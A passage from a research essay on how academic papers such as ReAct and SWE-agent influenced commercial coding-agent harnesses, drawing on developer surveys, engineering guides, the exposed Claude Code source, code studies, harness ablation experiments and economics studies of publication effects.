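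Both accounts may be true, since a choice that took little effort can become a strategy once it succeeds. But they differ on whether publishing the idea earlier could have brought the launch forward. If there was an overhang, it could have, because the model was ready and only the product was missing. If the product was ahead of the models, publishing earlier would mostly have meant a longer wait for better models.

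#### Credit and secrecy

Authors have reasons to overstate their influence. In his research statement, Yao wrote that language agents, a field he helped establish, "unlock next-gen AI products like ChatGPT plugins and Microsoft Copilot". He offered no evidence that the teams behind either product had used his work. He was more modest on the podcast, when he was no longer looking for an academic job.

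Company staff, unlike academic authors, have an incentive to understate the influence of outside research. They can safely credit their users, their culture or the scale of their training, but naming an outside paper could show competitors what to read. Statements that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight. If an engineer at a frontier developer says that the team copied a university's method, that is strong evidence of use. An author's statement that a company didn't need the paper is likewise strong evidence that the paper wasn't necessary, provided that the author knows what the company already had.

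Confidentiality would be harder to protect in a survey of frontier developers than it was for Mansfield, who could publish averages over 25 information-processing companies without exposing any of them. An average over three or four developers would reveal a good deal, and each company could subtract its own answers to learn something about the others.

#### Executives and engineers

Mansfield's respondents were often top research executives who relied partly on data from their subordinates. An executive may know what delayed a product launch but is less likely to know which paper an engineer consulted while writing the agent loop. The managers whose answers Roach and Cohen compared with patent citations were in a similar position.

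This problem is easier to solve for agents, because the research teams are small. Fulford says deep research had three or four researchers for most of its development, and Chu says the computer-use team had about six to eight. Investigators could interview everyone on both teams in a week.

### Questions for a survey of agent developers

A survey of agent developers should ask about one part of one dated release at a time, such as the search method in Claude Code's first public version. Questions about whole products would invite vague answers such as "ReAct influenced it". The sample should include parts that teams later removed and products they never launched, or it will miss ideas that slowed teams down.

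The questions could run in this order:

1. When did you start work on this part, what did the first version do, and which dated records show it?
2. Where did the idea come from? The choices should include papers, colleagues, former employers, rival products, open code, users and suggestions from an AI model.
3. What else did you try, and how close was it to working when you stopped?
4. Suppose that this paper had never appeared, but its authors had still done the work and everyone else had published as they did. When would you have had something as good? Give an early, a middle and a late date.
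5. What if no university group had published on the problem?
6. When were the base model, the computing power and the safety tests ready, and what finally determined the launch date?

The first two questions don't name a paper, because developers who hear a famous one named may feel they ought to have used it. In a later survey that Webre describes, Mansfield similarly asked 66 companies each to name five academic researchers whose work had contributed most to their new products, and then surveyed the 321 researchers they named. Investigators could likewise contact the researchers whom developers name and ask about drafts, talks and private conversations.

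The fourth and sixth questions may need different respondents. Suppose an engineer had a method ready in month 6 and estimates that without the paper it would have been ready in month 10, with a range of month 7 to month 18. On this evidence alone, the paper saved four months. But the manager responsible for the launch says the base model wasn't ready until month 9. Without the paper, the product would then have come out in month 10 instead of month 9, so the paper sped up the launch by one month, with a range of zero to nine.

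Investigators could also test how readily developers credit papers by asking about some that couldn't have influenced the product. Search-R1, for example, came out after deep research launched, so a developer who says it influenced the launch version is misremembering, unless they saw the work before it was public. If a fifth of respondents credit such papers, investigators should discount the credit given to plausible ones. They could also interview the same people a year later to see how much their answers had changed.

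Asking developers before the paper exists would be even better. Wu says that the Claude Code team plans around what it expects models to do well in three months, so developers are used to making forecasts of this kind. Each quarter, an independent body could ask teams to list their unsolved problems and predict when they will solve them, and keep the answers sealed. When somebody publishes a solution to one of the problems, the sealed prediction is an estimate of *I* unaffected by hindsight. Teams may be too optimistic, but the body could measure that by checking their predictions for problems on which nobody else published.

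## Developer documentation, open code and leaked code

Written records are one way to check what developers remember. OpenAI and Anthropic publish engineering guides to building agents. OpenAI and Google have also released the source code of their coding harnesses, and Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's. Outsiders can use these sources to learn in detail how a harness works, but usually not where its design came from.

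### Engineering guides

Anthropic published *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, in December 2024, two months before it launched Claude Code. The article distinguishes agents, in which the model decides what to do next, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the sequence in advance. It describes five kinds of workflow, each resembling previously published research.

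| Workflow in the guide | What happens | Similar published work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call to the model works on the output of the last | Agentless, which locates faulty code, repairs it and then tests the repair |
| Routing | The program sorts requests and sends each kind to a suitable prompt or model | RouteLLM, which chooses between a stronger and a cheaper model |
| Parallelization | Several calls work on parts of a task, or on the same task and then vote | Agentless again, which takes a majority vote among candidate repairs |
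| Orchestrator-workers | One model divides up the task and delegates the parts | Magentic-One, which has a lead agent and specialized sub-agents |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One model criticizes another's work until it is good enough | Reflexion, in which an agent reflects on failed attempts before retrying |

Schluntz and Zhang name none of this work. They describe agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", which is close to ReAct without the written reasoning, but they give no source for the description. The only outside test they name is SWE-bench Verified. They say the guide draws on Anthropic's experience building agents and on what its customers reported.

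That account may be complete, since many programmers would think on their own of splitting a task into steps or having a second model check the first one's work. The guide also has no reference list, so a paper's absence from the guide is even weaker evidence than its absence from a system card.

One phrase in the guide does look borrowed. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to put as much care into the "agent-computer interface", meaning the tools and instructions a model works with, as designers put into interfaces for people. Yang and colleagues had introduced the term in the SWE-agent paper seven months earlier. Schluntz and Zhang probably knew the paper, because Anthropic had built an agent for the SWE-bench test, whose first author, Carlos Jimenez, is also the second author of SWE-agent. But they present the phrase as an analogy with "human-computer interface", which they could have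 thought of independently. The missing credit has already caused confusion in a study by Barbaste and colleagues, which attributes the concept to SWE-agent near the start and to Anthropic's guide near the end.

OpenAI's account of its coding agent is more technical. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. When the model calls a tool, Codex adds the output and queries the model again, repeating this until the model answers the user.

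Bolin doesn't mention any research paper. His main text doesn't use ReAct's labels, but they appear in the descriptions attached to the diagrams, where the model produces a thought and an action and then receives an observation. Such descriptions are mainly for readers who can't see the images, and whoever wrote these may have had no part in building Codex.

Both guides do name the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's published format for connecting tools to models. Customers need to know which tools they can connect, so OpenAI has a practical reason to name a competitor's format. That reason doesn't apply to the paper that suggested the loop.

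#### A guide compared with a development record

Engineers write guides to help customers build things. They usually leave out failed attempts and the order in which ideas arose, and they may simplify how the product works or recommend what the company sells. Schluntz and Zhang, for example, suggest that developers call a model directly before trying a framework, and Anthropic sells direct access to its models. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, is for engineering leaders and uses customers such as Coinbase and Intercom as examples.

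Companies can also revise a guide without changing its date. The current text of the December 2024 guide recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 for easy questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for hard ones, although Anthropic released both models in autumn 2025. An investigator who uses the guide to date an idea therefore needs an archived copy.

Some passages do record development. Anthropic's SWE-bench agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths after moving to another folder, so the team changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed MCP tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented the model's servers from reusing earlier computation. In both cases the design came from a failure the team saw itself. Bolin also says that many finer design decisions are recorded in Codex's public issues and pull requests (proposed code changes with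 the discussion attached), which are closer to a development record than his article is.

### The Claude Code exposure

Claude Code's harness runs on the customer's computer, so Anthropic has to send customers a working copy. Anthropic normally compresses the code into a form that people can hardly read. On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a file that lets people recover the original code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

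The Hacker News (2026) reported that the file gave access to nearly 2,000 source files containing more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic confirmed the exposure, attributed it to human error in packaging, and said that no sensitive customer data was involved. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, people had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic withdrew the version.

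The leak let outsiders read one of the most widely used closed harnesses as it stood on a known date. VentureBeat called the code a "literal blueprint" for competitors. A community project called Claw Code used it to reimplement Claude Code's architecture in Python and Rust.

A later product that shares one of Claude Code's internal designs may therefore have taken it from the leaked code, rather than from a paper or its developers' own work. The same may be true of some earlier products, because NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reports a similar leak in 2025.

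The code also contained material that customers might never have used. Engineers who studied it reported possible future features called Kairos and autoDream. Finding a technique in the source is therefore not enough to show that the working product used it.

### Two studies of source code

Barbaste and colleagues studied a copy of the exposed Claude Code source together with ten open harnesses, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They looked for two technologies that many writers on language models treat as central to agents, and found neither.

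The first was the general-purpose agent framework, a library such as LangChain or AutoGen that supplies a ready-made loop, tool handling and memory. Barbaste and colleagues checked each program's dependency list and searched about four million lines of code for import statements. No agent runtime, the part of the program that runs the agent, imported a framework. Gemini CLI, which is made by Google, did not use Google's own framework. They had expected to find frameworks in at least some of the open-source projects, and spent several weeks looking for counterexamples. The closest they found were OpenCode, which uses an outside library to communicate with models, and Aider, which can install a framework to search its own manual.

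This rules out the simplest way some papers could have influenced these products, which is through importing the software released with them. AutoGen came with software that Anthropic could have imported, but by March 2026 Claude Code had agents that delegated work to other agents without using that software. Anthropic's programmers could still have read the AutoGen paper and written their own version, which a search for imports would miss.

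The second missing technology was code search based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text so that a program can find similar pieces. The harnesses that search code all use other methods, such as text search, file names and tools that parse the code's structure. Researchers have published many systems for retrieving code, and one test of them, CodeRAG-Bench, found that retrieval helped a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Cherny recalled that early versions of Claude Code did use a search index, so we can't conclude that this research had no effect on the product.

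Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined thirteen open-source coding agents and excluded Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. He found five basic loop designs:

- the ReAct loop
- generating code, testing it and repairing it
- making a plan and then carrying it out
- making several separate attempts
- searching through a tree of possible actions

Eleven of the thirteen agents combine more than one of these. Seven, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, have a plain ReAct loop as their main structure. Tracing a paper into a combined design requires first deciding which part it could have supplied. Rombaut, for example, calls Reflexion foundational to the test-and-repair loop, but programmers ran tests and fixed failures long before language models existed.

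Rombaut's sample includes research systems as well as products, and some of the research systems use what Barbaste and colleagues could not find. Moatless Tools searches code with embeddings, and Prometheus runs on the LangGraph framework. Moatless Tools also uses Monte Carlo tree search, while Codex CLI and Gemini CLI don't use tree search. Some published techniques have therefore spread through research code without reaching these companies' harnesses, so counting the public projects that implement a paper would overstate its use in frontier products.

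The two studies also differ on what counts as ReAct. Barbaste and colleagues write that all eleven harnesses they studied, including Aider, implement variations of it. Rombaut puts Aider in a separate category because its user chooses the files and its model can't call any tools. In both studies, the researchers use the label "ReAct" to describe what the code does, so it isn't evidence that the programmers had the paper in mind.

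### When a similarity is evidence of borrowing

The clearest example from a frontier developer is hooks, which are user-defined commands that the harness runs at set points, for instance to check a file after the model has edited it. In April 2026, hooks were still a distinctive feature of Claude Code. By July, Codex had them too, and Barbaste and colleagues found that it used exactly the same event names as Claude Code.

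To judge how strongly this match suggests copying, an investigator has to estimate how likely it would be without copying. Any harness with hooks will probably have one event before each tool call and another after it, but programmers can name these events in many ways. Claude Code uses PreToolUse and PostToolUse, while the harness Mistral Vibe uses before_tool and after_tool.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five event names has a 20% chance of matching by coincidence, and that a team copying the feature would keep all five names 90% of the time. If the names were chosen independently, the chance of all five matching by coincidence would be about 0.03%, and the likelihood ratio would be about 2,800. But a programmer who has chosen PreToolUse will probably choose PostToolUse as well. If the five names came from only two independent choices, the chance of coincidence would be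 4% and the ratio 22.5, which is still strong evidence.

The investigator also has to establish who copied whom, and whether both could have copied somebody else. Claude Code had hooks before Codex did. Codex also accepts Claude Code's plugin format and can import its saved sessions and settings, so OpenAI's programmers had clearly studied the product. They didn't need the leaked source to learn the names of the hook events, because users write hooks themselves and have to know those names.

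OpenAI had a good commercial reason to copy Anthropic's hook names, because customers can then switch to Codex without rewriting their hooks. The match is therefore very strong evidence that OpenAI used Anthropic's interface, but weak evidence that OpenAI needed it or launched hooks any sooner because of it.

#### Why a similar loop is weak evidence

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) includes the complete 18-line loop of Ark, a small agent Valente built for teaching and research. The loop calls the model to choose a tool, stops if the model has finished, and otherwise runs the tool and records the result. Codex follows the same steps. Almost any agent needs them, so finding them in a product is very weak evidence that it drew on a particular paper, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

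Ark is also a useful test of what can be learned from code, because Valente states his sources. He began by following the ReAct paper and also relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's articles about Codex and Claude Code. Someone who saw only the 18-line loop could not tell that he had used any of these. The trace of ReAct is in Ark's system prompt, which tells the model to write a thought, an action and the action's input.

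Even that trace may be gone from frontier products, because the models now learn to reason during training. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a separate, partly encrypted item.

#### Names with more than one explanation

Five of Rombaut's thirteen agents edit a file by specifying the exact text to replace and the new text. He attributes this to independent discovery, because the developers could each have found that models handle exact text better than line numbers. That is plausible for the method, but three of the five, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Agentless, also name the tool str_replace_editor, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Agentless uses the tool only in its code for Anthropic's models, so the common source may well be a tool format from Anthropic. Developers could still have discovered the method separately and copied only the name, perhaps because the models had already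 been trained on it.

Another harness, Pi, copies Claude Code's request headers, the opening of its prompt and the capitalization of its tool names so that people can use Pi with their Claude subscriptions. This copying is certainly deliberate, but it provides no evidence about where the rest of Pi's design came from.

The kinds of similarity in the two studies can be roughly ranked by how strongly they support borrowing:

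| Similarity | Example | Innocent explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program began as a copy of another | DARS-Agent and SWE-agent | Hardly any | Close to proof |
| A comment in the code names a source | Hermes and several other harnesses | The programmer noticed the resemblance later | Very strong |
| Several arbitrary names match | Hooks in Codex and Claude Code | Both copied a third source | Strong |
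| The feature matches but the names differ | Hooks in Mistral Vibe and Claude Code | Users of both wanted the same thing | Moderate at most |
| The loop is similar | Codex and Ark | An agent needs such a loop | Very weak |

### Borrowing between products

The clearest borrowing in these studies is between products. Barbaste and colleagues compared their April copies of eight harnesses with the July versions. By July, OpenHands had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and the design of its task-delegation tool. OpenCode, which was new to the July study, looks for instructions in the folder where Claude Code users keep theirs. Code comments in Hermes, an open harness from Nous Research, credit OpenCode for the method Hermes uses to match edits, Codex for its approval system and two other products for further parts.

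Papers may still matter as much as rival products. A company gains customers by making its product compatible with a popular one, but it gains none by copying the names in a paper, so someone who takes an idea from a paper is more likely to write new code with new names. The searches that failed to find the two missing technologies also looked for software rather than paper titles, and a search for titles might have found something.

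Developers can also pick up a paper's idea from a product. If Schluntz and Zhang learned about agent-computer interfaces from the SWE-agent paper, and a developer then learned about them from Anthropic's guide, the paper influenced that developer, even though the developer would honestly credit Anthropic.

Copying between products also affects how much sooner a paper can bring a capability to market. In April, two of the four large model developers had a harness with a planning mode, in which the agent can read files but not change them. By July, all four did. Suppose a paper describes a method in month 0. Without the paper, company A would have found the method and launched it in month 6, and company B would have found it alone in month 12. If B can see how the method works by using A's product, it would have had the idea in month 6 anyway, so the paper gives B the idea six months sooner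 rather than 12. This applies only to methods that a rival can see, which excludes most of what happens in training.

#### Influence from the guides

Anthropic's guides may have influenced other companies' products. Barbaste and colleagues found that the harnesses of the four large model developers closely match the advice Anthropic published between December 2024 and September 2025. The researchers don't determine whether the developers followed the advice or learned the same lessons on their own, and suggest interviewing engineers to find out.

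The number of harnesses consistent with the advice is weaker evidence than it looks. If three harnesses copied a design from a fourth, their agreement is closer to one observation than to four. Advice that developers had reason to ignore would be more informative. In its 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have few parts that agents can work on in parallel. Yet seven of the eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, let one agent delegate coding work to others. Barbaste and colleagues point out that the harnesses mostly use delegation to explore code, which fits the warning better. Still, their use of delegation suggests that developers were not simply following Anthropic's recommendations. The same question will arise with Anthropic's later guides, such as its November 2026 guide to always-on agents.

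### What code leaves out

A harness's code doesn't include the model or the data and rewards used to train it. If OpenAI had trained a model on thousands of ReAct transcripts, Codex's repository could look exactly as it does now.

Companies are also moving parts of the harness out of public code. When a conversation grew too long, early versions of Codex used public instructions to have the model summarize it. Codex now sends the conversation to OpenAI's servers, which return a shorter, partly encrypted version. In January 2026 Codex's instructions for each model were in the public repository, but by July they came from a server. Google announced in May that a closed program, Antigravity CLI, would replace Gemini CLI, and in June it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers.

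A reader also can't reliably infer the reasons for a choice from the code. Codex resends the whole conversation every time it calls the model, although OpenAI offers a setting that would avoid this. Bolin explains that the programmers didn't use the setting mainly because they wanted to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their data. Someone who saw only the code might think they had overlooked it.

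The alternatives a team had are even harder to identify. A finished program contains the method the team chose and perhaps traces of others. For example, Codex's source code has a file for a type of sub-agent called awaiter, which the program doesn't currently use. The file alone doesn't show whether the team abandoned the idea or hasn't finished it.

The public history of an open project can help with both problems. An investigator could search the histories of Codex and Gemini CLI for paper titles, authors' names and links, and read the discussion from when each feature first appeared. A pull request that added a feature and linked to a paper would be good evidence of use, and one that compared the paper's method with the team's own working version would be evidence about need. But the developers of Codex CLI may have made the basic choices in private before OpenAI launched it in April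 2025. For Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues had only the March 2026 snapshot, without a record of how the code developed.

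## Experiments on what a technique adds and what publication changes

Even a complete record of how a team built its product would show only which techniques the team used, not whether they made the product better. Running the same agent with and without a technique can show whether it helps. Finding out whether publishing an idea changes what other people do takes a different kind of experiment, and the two results needn't agree. Developers can copy a published technique that does nothing, and publishing a very good one may change nothing because every company able to use it already has it.

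### What ReAct's thoughts add

To measure what the written thoughts contributed, Yao and colleagues deleted them from their worked examples and kept the actions. For the household game ALFWorld, they wrote three examples of each type of chore and made six prompts from pairs of them. The best success rate among the six prompts was 71% with thoughts (ReAct) and 45% without. ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst prompt, at 48%, scored higher than the best one without thoughts.

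On WebShop, the simulated shopping site, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement for 40.0% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% without thoughts. Two systems trained on the site scored about 29%. Thoughts helped much less on factual tasks, adding 1.7 percentage points on HotpotQA and two points on the fact-checking test FEVER.

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested which features of the ReAct prompt mattered. They changed only the worked examples in the ALFWorld set-up. They ran two versions of GPT-3.5 on 134 games and, to save money, ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60.

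In one variation, they moved all of an example's thoughts before its first action, so the example no longer alternated between thinking and acting. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase with no information about the task. In a third, they kept the thoughts but took both examples from a different type of chore. The table shows the percentage of games each model won.

| Model | Original ReAct prompt | All thoughts first | Stock phrase | Examples of a different chore |
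|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct works because its examples closely resemble the test task, not because of what the thoughts contain or where they appear. The results in the last column are surprising because the chores share most of their actions. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere but the task was to put two objects there.

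But similar examples can't explain the gap that Yao and colleagues found, because their prompts without thoughts used the same examples. Similarity may explain why both kinds of prompt worked at all. The stock phrase is a better test of what the thoughts add, and its results differ between models. The GPT models did about as well with the stock phrase as with real thoughts, or better. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four with the original prompt, won 34 of its 60 games with real thoughts and 18 with the stock phrase. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

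Yao and colleagues also described ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, which seems to contradict Verma and colleagues. Both can be right, because all six original prompts used examples of the same type of chore as the test.

GPT-4 also did surprisingly badly with ReAct, winning only 23% of its games, while PaLM, a much older model, averaged 57%. Part of the reason may be that the newer models had trouble with the game's commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed a thought with an invalid action 80% of the time. A low score in such a test may therefore depend more on how well a model handles one text format than on whether reasoning helps it.

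The second column matters most for tracing influence. Writing out a plan and then acting on it is close to chain-of-thought prompting, which was public before ReAct. If this approach did better than ReAct on OpenAI's own models, a team working with those models in 2023 had another way to get the same capability, which weakens the claim that the team needed ReAct.

### Tests of harness components

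More recent experiments keep the model fixed and change the harness. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve a harness without human help. One agent attempted tasks, a second analysed its failures, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. All three ran on GPT-5.4. The initial harness had only a command line as a tool, and the agents spent ten rounds improving it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. The success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness.

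Lin and colleagues then added each type of change to the original harness separately. The "memory" was 12 written lessons from earlier failures. The new command-line tool displayed hints from nearby files. The "middleware", code that runs between the model's steps, made the agent check its work once more before finishing. The system prompt contained 79 lines of general instructions.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
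|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With the new tool only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With the system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| With all four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The gains from the three helpful changes, measured separately, add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone did ten points better than the complete harness. According to Lin and colleagues, this happens because the memory, the middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to recheck its work, so together they use up its limited time on repeated checks.

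Memory's contribution therefore depends on what else is in the harness. Adding it to the bare harness raised the score by 5.6 points. Removing it from the finished harness might lower the score by less, because other parts do some of the same work, but Lin and colleagues don't report that test. The same problem would arise in estimating how much a paper contributed to a commercial harness by suggesting one of its components.

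Barbaste and colleagues cite these results as quantitative support for what they saw in the code of commercial harnesses, but the support is rather weak. The middleware's gain of 2.2 points amounts to two more tasks out of 89, and the system prompt's loss is about the same size. Lin and colleagues ran the process only once, and they chose the best version by its score on the same tasks they had used to develop it. On a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness solved 75.6% of 500 tasks, compared with 75.2% for the original. The finished harness used 12% fewer tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

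None of the four changes corresponds to a single published paper. The basic loop was already in the original harness, so these results can't show how much the loop contributes. They show that GPT-5.4 can complete about 70% of the tasks with little more than a loop and a command line.

### Why a gain can disappear on a later model

Lin and colleagues also tried the finished harness, unchanged, with other models. It added 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all of which scored below GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 itself, the gain was 7.3 points at the reasoning setting used during development, but only 2.3 at both a lower and a higher setting. They suggest that a stronger model itself produces much of what the harness supplies. The time limits also fitted one setting better than the others.

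In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a clearer pattern when they added two modules to a plain ReAct agent. A "critic" can block an action before the agent carries it out. A "context manager" keeps a summary of what the agent has established and rejects a final answer that the evidence doesn't support. They gave each model three attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified (except a few that the test software couldn't run) and in GAIA, a set of questions that require research and reasoning.

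| Model | Gain on GAIA | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | +6.5 points | +7.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +1.0 point | −0.3 points |

The transcripts suggest that this is because a check on whether the agent has finished helps only if the agent would otherwise stop too soon. On the coding tasks, Qwen tested its work appropriately in 4.6% of its runs, while Opus already did so in 78%. The context manager rejected 93% of Qwen's final answers but only 20% of Opus's.

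A poor version of the modules could also lower scores, which fell by one to five points when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as context manager for Opus. An outsider who tests a published technique and finds no benefit may have built it badly.

Training can also change which technique looks best. Yao and colleagues compared four methods on HotpotQA: ReAct, actions alone, reasoning alone and plain answers. ReAct was the worst of the four as a prompt on the two smaller PaLM models, but the best on both after fine-tuning. In 2022, a company that tried ReAct only as a prompt on a small model might reasonably have dropped a technique it would have kept after fine-tuning.

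An experiment with a 2026 model is poor evidence about what a technique did for a product launched in 2023. The right test would use the model the developers had at the time, if it is still available.

Such a test could also help estimate how much time a gain in capability saves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will launch an agent once it scores 70% on an internal test. The agent now scores 63%, better models add two points a month, and a newly published technique would add seven points immediately. With the technique, the company can launch now instead of waiting three and a half months for better models. If it would have found the technique itself after two months, publication brings the launch forward by only two months. Testing the technique on a model from a year later may show no gain, even though publication saved those two months.

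### Why outsiders can't test a closed model's training

Lin and colleagues could experiment with GPT-5.4 because OpenAI lets customers send the model any prompt and build their own software around it. Outsiders can't experiment with its training. To measure what transcripts of reasoning and acting contributed to the model, they would have to retrain it without those transcripts. That would take the original data, the training code, a great deal of computing power and a list of the examples to leave out.

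Changing the prompt is a poor substitute, because a model trained to reason before it acts will still do so after the instruction is deleted. Turning the model's reasoning down as far as the settings allow is slightly better, but it may exaggerate what the training added. The model learned to depend on its reasoning, and a model trained from the start to act without reasoning might have learned other ways to do the tasks.

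Outsiders can instead train a smaller, open model with and without the technique, but the result may not hold for a larger model. When Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM models on HotpotQA, adding thoughts to actions made the two smaller models worse and the largest one better. Developers face the same problem because they can rarely afford to repeat a full training run to measure the effect of one technique.

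### Whether publication changes what others do

A technique adds the same capability whether a team read about it or thought of it, so to measure the effect of publication, researchers need to compare similar pieces of knowledge, some of which became public while others stayed private or came out later. Economists have found two ways to make this comparison. A third design comes close by following discoveries that two teams made separately.

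#### Adding articles to Wikipedia at random

For a randomized experiment in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) had PhD students write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and held back the rest. They used software to measure how closely papers in 50 chemistry journals resembled each article's wording before the upload and three to nine months after.

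Papers moved slightly towards the wording of the articles that Thompson and Hanley uploaded. They moved away from the wording of the control articles, which were held back, because scientific language drifts. The difference between the two groups was 0.12 percentage points on the similarity measure, which Thompson and Hanley translate into about one meaningful word in every 830. Most of this difference came from the drift in the control group, so comparing papers before and after the upload without a control group would have found only about a third of the effect.

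Citations would have missed nearly all of this influence, because only about 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence of large-scale errors of omission, in a case where authors have a reason to hide the source because citing an encyclopaedia goes against university guidelines.

The wording changed in introductions, results and conclusions, but Thompson and Hanley found no significant effect on methods sections, which matter most for agent products. It may have been too early to see one, since chemists probably plan most experiments more than nine months before they publish. In Zastrow's (2017) report for *Nature*, Adam Dunn, a data scientist at Macquarie University, praised the study's design but questioned whether it showed that Wikipedia shapes scientific ideas.

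The experiment also didn't test first publication, because its topics came from textbooks and course outlines. Thompson and Hanley changed only how easy the topics were to find. Zastrow reports that the effect was larger for authors in lower-income countries, and Hanley suggests that some of them can't afford expensive journals. Staff at a frontier developer can read any paper they like, so easier access to the same knowledge would probably matter less to them, though withholding a paper altogether could matter more.

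Thompson and Hanley randomized topics rather than readers, which makes the small number of AI companies less of an obstacle to a similar experiment. In principle, researchers could publish a random half of a set of agent methods and count how many from each half turn up in products. If publication raised the share of methods that reach at least one product from 20% to 40%, the experiment would need about 160 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thompson and Hanley couldn't draw conclusions from a second set of 45 Wikipedia articles, on econometrics, because the articles got so few readers.

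Measuring the outcome is a harder problem. Chemists publish their papers in full, so anyone with access can search the text. An equivalent study of agents would have to examine each company's harness and training data, and a company that knew about the experiment could spoil it by inventing the withheld methods itself.

#### Publishing patents earlier

In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) used a change in the law as a natural experiment. American patent applications used to stay secret until the patent office granted them, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. From 29 November 2000, the office had to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Applicants could opt out only if they didn't seek protection abroad.

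Many inventors file the same invention in Europe, where the patent office had always published applications after 18 months. Hegde and colleagues collected 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003 that had a matching European application. They compared how later patents cited each application in a pair, before and after the law changed. Both applications describe the same invention, so the comparison controls for its quality.

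Earlier publication increased later citations to the American patents by 14.7% over ten years, and the average wait for the first few citations fell by 25 to 29%. Very similar patents became less common, which suggests that fewer companies were duplicating each other's work. Companies in fields where the law had shortened secrecy the most also increased their research and development spending. An extra 16 months of earlier publication was associated with about 4% more spending. If AI companies react in the same way, a publication could change their budgets as well as their methods.

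The estimated reduction in secrecy is about two years in the working paper and about 1.5 years in the journal version (Hegde and colleagues, 2023). In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, Hegde and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound. Anyone could already read the European twin after 18 months, so the law only added a second, more convenient copy. The study can detect an effect only if American inventors don't fully keep up with European patents, and Hegde and colleagues give several reasons to believe they don't.

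The wait for citations may have shortened partly because an application is easier to cite once the local patent office has published it. Faster citation also doesn't necessarily mean that products arrive sooner. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, come closer to measuring acceleration by studying the same law's effect on biomedical licences, which let one company use another's invention. On average, the delay before a licensing deal fell by about 10 months, roughly half the time by which publication moved forward. However, a biomedical company may still need years of trials after licensing an invention before it can launch a product.

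The patent study's most encouraging result for AI is that the effects were largest in fields where applicants most often opted out of early publication, which suggests that they valued secrecy. But the new law forced these inventors to reveal their own work, whereas the secretive AI companies are only readers of a university paper on agents. A closer parallel to the patent law would be a law that made OpenAI and Anthropic publish their training methods after 18 months.

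To copy the design, researchers would also need a change in publication dates that affected some agent methods and not others. Comparing products only before and after the change wouldn't work, because new models are released so often that their effects would hide the effect of any one rule. The companies would also have to leave public records of what they used, as patent applicants do through their citations. Even then, three or four developers would be too few to reveal an average effect, as patents from thousands of companies can.

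#### Discoveries made twice

In *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science*, Marx and Hsu (2022) used twin discoveries to study why academics turn some discoveries into businesses. They searched decades of scientific papers for pairs published within a year of each other by different authors, with at least half of their citations in common. They kept only papers that later authors cited side by side in the same brackets, which suggests that those authors couldn't credit the discovery to one team. This left 23,851 papers on 11,923 discoveries.

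They used patents and government grants to small businesses to check whether an author of each paper had taken the discovery to a start-up. They found 228 cases, about 1% of the papers. A team was 4.1 percentage points more likely to do this if one of its members had previously worked with a "star commercializer", an academic who has founded unusually many companies.

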